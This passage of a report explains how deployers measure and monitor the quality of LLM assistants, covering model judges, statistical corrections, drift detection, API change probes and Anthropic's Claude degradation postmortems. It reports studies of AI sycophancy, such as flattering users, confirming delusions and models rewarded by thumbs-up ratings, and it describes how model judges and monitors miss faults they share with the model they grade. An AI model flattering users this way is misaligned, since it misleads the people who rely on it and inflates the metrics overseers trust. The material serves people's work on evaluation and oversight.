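Suppose the judge flags 6.0% of 10,000 answers. Pharmacists label another 1,000 random answers and find 40 bad ones, while the judge flags 62 of the same 1,000. The judge overcounted by 2.2 percentage points, so the estimate is 6.0% − 2.2%, or 3.8%. The margin of error covers both the sampling error in the large set and the uncertainty about the judge's error in the small one. The margin is valid even if the judge is inaccurate, because inaccuracy only makes it wider.

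A poor judge can add more noise than information, and *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the labelled set)

The staff use the human labels alone when λ = 0 and the original method when λ = 1. The software sets λ to the value that makes the margin smallest, here about 0.46, which gives an estimate of 3.9%. The next table applies the standard variance formulas to the pharmacy's judge, assuming a true rate of 3.9%, 10,000 machine labels and 1,000 human labels.

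| Method | Centres on | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw count | 6.0% | ±0.5 |
| Human labels alone | 3.9% | ±1.2 |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 3.9% | ±1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 3.9% | ±1.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 3.9% | ±1.0 |

The raw count has the smallest margin of error, but its estimate is wrong. Only the tuned method improves on human labels alone, and the gain is modest. Without the judge, the staff would need about 1,560 human labels to get the same precision. At Commey's prices, they save at least $560 of human work by spending $100 to $500 on machine verdicts. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that prediction-powered inference gave tighter intervals than the sensitivity and specificity correction, and proved that this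 holds for large samples.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

Prediction-powered inference also needs human labels from the same traffic as the machine labels. If the staff reuse January's labels in March and the failure rate has changed, the estimate will be biased. Lee and colleagues show that the older formula still works in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. The staff can avoid relying on that assumption by labelling a small random sample in every period.

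### What users' reactions measure

Users can point out faults that no rubric covers. They do so directly, through ratings and complaints, and indirectly, through actions such as rephrasing a question, asking for another answer or abandoning the chat. The indirect signals are common but ambiguous, because someone who leaves after one answer may have given up or may have got what they needed.

Ratings come from a small, unrepresentative group of users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a deployment in which ratings suggested that 34% of answers were satisfactory, while the corrected figure was 83%. Dissatisfied users would have to be about nine times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating to produce that gap. Both figures are hard to check because they come from Morandi and Viswanathan's own earlier filing. In tests with simulated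 ratings, their correction was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for a simple average. The correction needed outside estimates of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, and versions without good estimates were still off by 22 to 33 points.

Users' written comments are often more useful than their ratings. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and asked models to improve the answer with or without seeing the objection. The larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. About half of the objections they first collected were too personal to help other users, such as a complaint that a pasta recipe wasn't vegan. Liu, Zhang and Choi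 (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that feedback from chat logs improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

User satisfaction, even if measured perfectly, would be a poor measure of safety because people can only object to harms they notice. If a model wrongly tells a customer that two medicines are safe together, the customer sees a clear, friendly answer and has every reason to give it a thumbs-up. Others may notice a problem but not know that they can report it.

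People may also like an answer for the same quality that makes it harmful. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants on sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In one, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality.

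Real ratings show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion of persecution. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly come to believe something false, but well below average where users had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret. These comparisons show that a company could raise its ratings while making its model less safe, though not how the same users would have rated a better answer. OpenAI had used thumbs-up data to train a 2025 version of GPT-4o that proved excessively flattering.

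Sycophancy does not always lead to worse decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which the standard model was measurably sycophantic, yet people who consulted it became more accurate on questions with a right answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened one of the benefits, the tendency of people's choices to converge. Staff therefore have to grade the content of the advice rather than treat a flattering tone as proof of harm.

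### Judges that share the model's weaknesses

Many companies use one of their own models to judge another. This creates two risks, favouritism and shared ignorance.

Judges' favouritism towards their own or related models is easier to measure. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, even after controlling for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favour their own outputs even when grading against a rubric. On medical and coding tasks, the effect grew with answer length. Part of any such gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because a strong model family may produce better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons don't separate this difference from bias. Monitoring teams can use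 a small set of human labels to correct the overall count for favouritism.

Ignorance shared by the assistant and the judge is harder to deal with. If an error in the training data leads the assistant to say that two medicines are safe together, a judge trained on similar data may make the same mistake. A corrected count would include such failures on average, but the judge would still pass each answer.

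Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked for this effect by planting faults in good answers, such as deleting the part of a database command that limited it to inactive users. They had Gemini 3 Flash choose between a repaired answer and one that was still faulty. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could repair the fault by itself, but in only 72.2% where it had needed a hint. This fits the idea that models can't judge what they can't fix. But some faults may be harder for any judge to spot, so the result does not prove that a judge from another family would have done better.

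A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also missed many repairs. In cases where the larger model had fixed a planted fault only with the help of feedback, the judge preferred the repaired answer 54.6% of the time, with ties counted as misses. The figure for real conversations was 34%, but it is less reliable because a model decided which answers counted as repaired, and its labels matched human judgments poorly on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on planted faults).

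### Whether layered grading solves these problems

Teams usually combine methods so that each covers the weaknesses of the others. A cheap model screens everything, a stronger judge grades what remains, and people check a sample. User complaints provide further evidence. Rao and colleagues report that the balance between automated and human checks was still an open question at the NIST workshops.

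Sharma and colleagues used this design on 1.5 million Claude conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out those with negligible risk, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the severity of the rest. The screen kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem. Later stages never see what the screen discards, so if Opus recognised 80% of the problems it received, the two stages together would catch about 72%. Opus's ratings fell within one severity level of a human rating more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a severe case rated as moderate counts as a success. Both graders were also from the same family as the model they were judging.

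Using judges from several companies helps less than one would expect. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The design effect that discounts messages from the same conversation applies here too, so nine votes are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. On one dataset the panel was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member scored 84.2%. Polling a single judge repeatedly is no better. Yang and colleagues raised one weak judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2% by using five votes instead of one.

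These shared errors also undermine the common practice of sending only disputed cases to people. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. People would have reviewed the other 681 and never seen the 29. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer disputes. But people still need to check some of the answers that every judge passed.

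Layering works better when some of the items people review are chosen at random. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends each item to cheap or expensive models, depending on what the item needs, and gives uncertain items a higher chance of human review. It then weights the results to account for those chances, as in the pharmacy's targeted sample, so the overall estimate remains unbiased even if every judge shares the same blind spot. The method does not identify the individual customers whose bad answers nobody reviewed.

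The pharmacy can find some of those customers through complaints, since a user may know something that no model does. It should send serious complaints straight to a pharmacist, because a model judge screening them first might dismiss faults it cannot recognise. But no grader can see a harm that leaves no trace in the conversation. Sharma and colleagues could count a harmful action only when the user returned and mentioned it in the same chat, so they regard their figures for actual harm as a likely minimum. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens, and those who don't notice it have no reason to complain.

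## Detecting a change in behaviour

Once the pharmacy's staff have a failure rate they trust, they can compare it with the rates from earlier weeks. A rise in bad answers from 5% to 7% could have several causes, and a rollback would fix only some of them. Customers may be asking harder questions, the AI company may have changed the model but kept its name, or a colleague may have edited the assistant's instructions. The assistant may also be unchanged, and the model judge or the pharmacists may have become stricter.

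### Five sources of drift

| What changed | Example | Signal that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | Flu season brings more questions about children's doses | The mix of questions shifts, but answers to reference prompts stay the same |
| The model behind the same name | The provider ships an unannounced update | Answers to reference prompts change even when staff send them straight to the model, without the pharmacy's instructions or software |
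| Instructions or software | A colleague shortens the instructions | Answers to reference prompts change in the full assistant but not in the bare model |
| The judge | The judge's provider updates it | The judge gives new scores to old answers |
| Standards | New medical guidance appears | Pharmacists give new grades to old answers |

Each check keeps something fixed. The reference prompts stay the same, so a change in the answers to them can't be due to new customers. The saved answers also stay the same, so a change in their scores must come from the grader. Staff need all of these checks because several things can change at once. For example, a provider might update the assistant's model and the grader on the same day.

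Engineers have older names for some kinds of drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses "data drift" for a shift in the inputs, "concept drift" for a change in how inputs relate to predictions, and "label drift" for a shift in the predictions. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that a language model in production can also drift when its document search, tools or refusal rules change.

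### Comparing two periods

To find out whether customers are asking different things, the staff can sort requests by topic and compare this week with a baseline period.

| Topic | Baseline | This week |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and opening hours | 50% | 40% |
| Side effects | 30% | 30% |
| Combining medicines | 20% | 30% |

The simplest measure is the total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in topic share and halves the result. Here it is 10 percentage points, so 10% of requests would have to switch topic to turn one mix into the other.

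Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) to check credit-scoring models. If p is a topic's baseline share and q is its share this week, then

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

The logarithm gives more weight to a change in a small category. In this example the index is about 0.06. It becomes infinite if a topic is missing from one period, so users of the index have to merge or adjust empty categories.

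The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids that problem. It first averages the two mixes to get m, here 45%, 30% and 25%, and then measures how far each mix is from the average:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

The result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Here it is about 0.01.

To detect a change in a quantity such as answer length, the staff can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each length, the test compares the share of answers up to that length in the two periods, then takes the largest gap. If 30% of answers used to have 100 words or fewer and 45% do now, the largest gap is at least 15 points. With 1,000 answers from each period, chance alone would produce a largest gap above about 6 points only 5% of the time.

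Free text has no ready-made categories. The method in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) creates them much as Clio does, by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and grouping similar texts into clusters. The software records each cluster's share of the baseline texts, assigns every new text to the nearest cluster, and compares the two sets of shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In tests on three datasets, using more clusters made the method more sensitive, but the gains tailed off at six to ten clusters. One weakness is that a completely new topic is assigned to whichever old cluster is closest. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, needs no clusters and checks whether texts from the same period resemble each other more than they resemble texts from the other period.

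In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) caution that a distance measures how large a change is, not whether it is bad. The pharmacy's PSI of 0.06 looks small, but questions about combining medicines, perhaps the riskiest kind, have risen by half. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest also tracking the total share of undesirable outcomes, or assigning each outcome a loss and tracking the expected loss.

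### Running reference prompts on a schedule

Because a model's answers vary, one new answer to a reference prompt is weak evidence that its behaviour has changed. Garcia-Lorite and Merino run the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh session, and group the answers that mean the same thing. They then compare each group's share of the answers.

Suppose one of the pharmacy's prompts is a question about whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. In the baseline, the model advises against it in 196 of 200 runs. A month later, it does so in only 180 of 200. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would occur only about once in a thousand comparisons, so the staff should investigate.

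If operators run the prompts once a week, a fault can last almost a week before they have any chance of seeing it. They should also run the prompts after every edit to the instructions, so that they can suspect the edit if the behaviour has changed.

Reference prompts, like other test prompts, miss problems that nobody thought of. They also go out of date. A set written in January has no questions about a drug launched in June. The prompts must also take the same route as customers' requests, because if a fault affects one server and the scheduled run never reaches it, the answers will look normal.

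### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have long used control charts to detect when a machine starts producing more defects, and the same method works for bad answers. Suppose the pharmacy grades 1,000 random answers a day and 5% normally fail. Chance alone gives the daily rate a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A control chart typically raises an alarm when a day's rate is more than three standard deviations from the baseline, here above about 7.1%. It would almost certainly catch a jump to 10% on the first day. But if the true rate rises to only 5.7%, most days stay below that limit, and the chart takes about four weeks on average to raise an alarm.

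A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small changes sooner because it carries evidence over from one day to the next. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Each day, the staff take the observed rate, subtract the baseline and a small allowance, and add the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, they reset it to zero:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + rate − baseline − allowance)

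Suppose the allowance is 0.35 points and the alarm threshold is 3.45 points. While the true rate stays at 5%, the allowance tends to bring the total back towards zero. If the rate rises to 5.7%, the total grows by an average of 0.35 points a day and crosses the threshold after about ten days.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies cumulative sums to a model's reasoning, gives the standard theory that the average wait for a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only linearly. A modest increase in delay can therefore make false alarms much rarer.

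A cumulative sum works less well when it relies on wrong assumptions about the data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses the method to detect when an answer starts to include invented content. A version that assumed bell-shaped data took 41 tokens (words or pieces of words) to raise an alarm, while one that learned the pattern from data took 11 to 13 in the cases it caught, at the same false alarm rate.

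### Why thresholds are conventions

The 5% significance level and the three-standard-deviation limit are conventions, as are the usual cut-offs for the population stability index. Many users treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift.

The meaning of a PSI cut-off depends on the sample size. With ten categories and 100 requests from each period, the PSI averages about 0.18 even if nothing has changed. With 10,000 requests from each, it averages about 0.002, so an important shift could stay well below a cut-off of 0.1. Significance tests, by contrast, can be too sensitive when samples are large. With 100,000 answers from each period, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test treats a gap of 0.6 points as significant, even if no customer would notice it.

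A sensible threshold depends on how serious a missed fault would be and how many false alarms the staff can investigate. Naveed and colleagues also conclude in their 2026 review that the choice depends on the system's goals and context.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If staff run one test a week at the 5% significance level, they have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year in which nothing changes. If they test 20 measures each week, they should expect about one false alarm a week.

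Repeating a standard test after every new observation can produce many false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) did this on streams of graded answers in which nothing had changed, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams.

Dividing the 5% by the number of planned tests would make real changes harder to detect, and continuous monitoring has no final number of tests. Li's method instead works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the next score will be lower than the baseline predicts. If quality hasn't dropped, these bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The staff can therefore check the balance as often as they like and raise an alarm if it reaches $20. On the unchanged streams, Li's version raised a false alarm only 3% of the time.

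### Telling a changed judge from a changed assistant

Li developed a method to work out whether a falling score is caused by a change in the product or in the judge. It uses "anchors", which are old answers with fixed human grades. After every five new answers, the current judge regrades one anchor. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human grades shifts, the method attributes the fall to the judge.

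Li tested this on public datasets of rated answers and summaries. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected a changed judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other, where it raised no alarm in the remaining ten. A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it also lowered the product's scores, but on the first dataset the method still attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

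The method needs enough anchors. Li also tested it with 50 anchors instead of 200, regrading one after every 20 answers and making the judge artificially harsher. The method then wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. A team that acted on those results would have rolled back a healthy system.

Comparing average scores can miss a more serious problem, such as a new judge that no longer separates good work from bad. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models grade the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was somewhat more lenient. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote different comments for each. They recommend a trial of about 200 gradings before switching judges. If only the average has moved, the team can adjust the scores. If the ranking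 has changed, the team has to regrade the old items. If the new judge no longer separates good from bad, the team should not use it.

Changed standards are harder to deal with because they make the anchors outdated. If new guidance leads pharmacists to reject answers they used to accept, the old human grades are no longer a fair reference, and a judge that follows the new guidance will look faulty. Li therefore recommends refreshing the anchors periodically. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that has people grade about 300 outputs every week, with extra weight on new catalogue items, where drift is most likely. These reviews also revealed gaps in the grading rubric that the statistics had not shown.

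### How many outputs it takes to detect a fault

Three hundred outputs a week can expose a weak rubric, but they are far too few to detect a fault that affects a small share of traffic. Suppose 5% of the pharmacy's answers normally fail, and a bug raises the failure rate to 50% on the requests it affects. If it affects a share s of all requests, the overall failure rate becomes 5% + 45% × s.

The staff grade a random sample from before the bug and another of the same size from after it. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real, and they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If p₁ and p₂ are the two overall failure rates, the number of graded outputs they need from each period is about

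n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Share of requests touched | Overall failure rate | Graded outputs per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 5.36% | about 59,000 |
| 4% | 6.8% | about 2,700 |
| 16% | 12.2% | about 230 |

The first and last shares match the start and peak of a bug in Anthropic's Claude in 2025. From the first row to the last, the share grows 20-fold but the required sample shrinks about 250-fold, mainly because the formula squares the difference between the failure rates. With a random sample of 300 a week, staff would have an 80% chance of noticing the bug only once it affected about 14% of requests.

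At Commey's prices, a model judge could grade 59,000 outputs for about $590 to $2,950, while human grading would cost at least $59,000. But the judge's mistakes make the difference between the periods harder to detect. With the 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity assumed earlier for the pharmacy's judge, the number of outputs needed rises to about 133,000.

Splitting the traffic can greatly reduce these numbers. Suppose 125 servers share the requests equally and the bug makes half the answers fail on just one of them, which handles 0.8% of traffic. The staff could grade 15 answers from each server, or 1,875 per period, and raise an alarm if six or more from any server are bad. They would then have about an 85% chance of catching the faulty server and less than a 1% chance that any healthy server would trigger an alarm. Treating the 5% baseline as known would by itself cut the 59,000 to about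 29,000, and the split accounts for the rest of the reduction.

As with any stratified sample, this works only if the fault affects some groups more than others. The staff should also split by model version, customer and topic, and use stricter cut-offs to allow for the extra tests. The log has to record these details. Li tested this with a mild drop in quality confined to one topic. Separate monitors for each topic could detect the drop, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did at any sampling rate tried.

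### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In one test, they told the models to think step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version skipped the steps and answered only yes or no.

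Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that these results showed a change in behaviour, which many readers had mistaken for a loss of capability. A model's capability is what it can do, and its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing. They also noted that the study marked code as a failure if the model put any other text around it, without checking whether the code was correct.

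Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the figures above come from this revised test. The March version still did well, perhaps because these composites were easier. Chen and colleagues drew them at random, so most were divisible by 2, 3 or 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with any factor below 30. But the revised data support part of the objection. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. Most of the 33-point drop therefore came from the June version not following that instruction.

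A change in behaviour can be as damaging to a deployer as a loss of capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it can break a product. Their criticism is more useful as advice on choosing reference prompts. The pharmacy's set needs safe combinations of medicines as well as dangerous ones, because an assistant that forbids everything would get a perfect score if every combination were dangerous.

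### How outsiders detect silent changes

The 2023 study compared versions that OpenAI had labelled with different dates. Researchers have since looked for changes that occur while a model's name stays the same. Frequent benchmark tests are expensive, so they have tried to find much smaller probes.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the letter "x" every hour and asked for one token in reply. Some services also return the probabilities the model gave its most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the team compared averages over 24 requests with averages over the next 24. In controlled tests on small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. A year of hourly checks would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices.

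The team monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public. None involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The count depends on thresholds the team chose, including a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. When the team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details. The method also needs those probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them.

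Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes using only the text of the reply. They search for prompts where the model's two most likely first words are almost tied. At the lowest randomness setting, the model gives one word on some runs and the other on the rest. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the words stops appearing. With up to five such prompts per endpoint, each run three times a day, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of these in its public changelog, which showed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The team chose inexpensive endpoints, so the rate may differ for leading models.

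Both methods react to almost any change, including new hardware, and neither shows whether the change is harmful. They take few resources to run and are best used to trigger a fuller test.

A customer who buys access through a reseller also needs to know whether the reseller is serving the model it advertises. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare the service with a trusted copy of the model on the customer's computer. They could detect compressed models, harmful retraining and hidden instructions, but the test won't work for a model whose weights are secret.

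Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe a test that requires only access to the official service. When asked to pick a number, letter or colour at random, models favour certain answers, which differ from model to model. The researchers ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with a stored record from a trusted source. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. It can also flag the correct model if a setting has changed. A dishonest reseller could recognise the questions and send only those to the real model.

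Small probes are poorly suited to detecting faults that affect few requests. The text-only method sends at most 15 requests a day to each endpoint, so a bug that touches 0.8% of requests would affect one of them about once every eight days, and a single odd answer would look like noise. The company running the servers is much more likely to find such a bug, because it can split the traffic by server.

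## How two periods of degraded Claude output went undetected

In 2025 and again in 2026, Anthropic took about a month to trace and fix faults that made Claude's answers worse, even though it runs its own service and can compare traffic across its servers. Users noticed the problems before the company's own checks detected them. Neither episode was a safety incident, but Anthropic would have relied on many of the same checks to catch a dangerous fault.

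### August to September 2025: three infrastructure bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the first episode to its infrastructure, the servers and software that run the models.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | A bug starts sending 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers |
| Early August | Users start to complain |
| August 25–26 | Two more bugs arrive with new deployments |
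| August 29 | A routine change makes the first bug much worse, and complaints spike |
| August 31 | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| September 2 | Anthropic rolls back the second bug |
| September 4 | Anthropic deploys a fix for the first bug and rolls back the third on the Haiku 3.5 model |
| September 12 | Anthropic rolls back the third bug on the Opus 3 model |
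| September 17 | Anthropic publishes its postmortem |

Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first complaints.

The first bug was a routing error that sent some short requests to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. The August 29 change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers.

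Routing was also "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, the user's next message was likely to go there too. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

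The second bug corrupted the output. A model writes one token at a time, and for each position it calculates a probability for every possible token. After a faulty configuration reached the servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, the software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely belongs there. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

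The third bug could remove the best token from consideration. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 98%. The software finds the most probable tokens, discards the very unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest, weighted by probability, so it nearly always picks "Paris". If the software drops "Paris" while ranking the tokens, it picks a worse one.

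Anthropic had found a similar problem in December 2024. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so different steps could rank different tokens as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they corrected the mismatch. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. The software used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Anthropic now uses the exact method.

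The company's public notices show how slowly it worked out what had gone wrong. The first described a fault in Opus 4.1 that had lasted 56.5 hours. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two other bugs as resolved, but three days later the company added that the second had also affected Opus 3.

### March to April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the second episode to three changes in the software around the model, not to the servers. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who sent requests directly to the model.

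| Change | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Limit on answer length | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. At "high", Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to "medium". Users soon reported that the product seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company eventually reversed its decision.

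The deletion bug came from a change meant to save money and time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. If a user returned after more than an hour, the new version was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also stopped the software from reusing stored computations, which Anthropic believes is why some customers hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

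The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the instructions one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

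Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, much sooner after the first fault appeared than it had in 2025. But it could not at first reproduce the problems through staff use or evaluations, and the first fault still lasted about as long as the routing error had.

### What hid the faults

In 2025 Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it tried changes on a small "canary" group before releasing them widely. Anthropic concedes that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. The evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray character breaks a program, for example, a coding agent may run the program, read the error message and fix it. The program then passes a benchmark that grades only the finished code, even though a user would have had to wait longer for it.

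Noise may also explain why the early tests missed the effect of the length limit. Suppose the 3% drop means three percentage points, and the old version solves 500 of 1,000 tasks while the new one solves 470. If staff treat the two scores as independent samples, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 9% of the time. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing the versions task by task instead. The test uses only the tasks that one version solves and the other fails, because the rest don't help show which version is better.

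If the two versions disagree on 100 tasks, the method confirms a drop only if the new version failed at least 65 that the old one solved. Without a real change, each version should solve about half of these tasks, and a result this unfavourable to the new version would occur only about twice in a thousand comparisons. With this method, Kübler and colleagues could confirm drops as small as 0.3%.

No statistical test would have found the deletion bug in an evaluation that never left a session idle for an hour. Anthropic called sessions left idle that long a "corner case", but some heavy users disagreed. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison counted 11 idle sessions on one computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. A test set based on how people used the product would probably have included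 long pauses.

Anthropic's staff used Claude Code every day, but often not the version customers had. An internal experiment with message queues made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the product displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public versions. The faulty code also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test. A commenter on the Hacker News thread *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* suggested that a test could miss the bug if it checked only that the software deletes old reasoning after an hour, and not that it keeps the reasoning that follows.

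Overlapping causes made both investigations harder. In 2025 the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. In 2026 each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and the first two overlapped for 12 days. Both times the combined effect looked like random variation. When complaints spiked on August 29, 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

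The first bug was hard to detect statistically in its early weeks because it affected so few requests. Comparing servers could have helped only if the company had graded answers from the servers that received the misrouted requests.

### Conversations that engineers could not read

Even after Anthropic knew that something was wrong, its engineers could not freely look up the bad answers. Anthropic says its privacy and security controls limit how and when engineers can open conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The company might therefore have had a record of a failure that the engineer trying to reproduce it could not see, whereas under zero retention a provider has no record at all.

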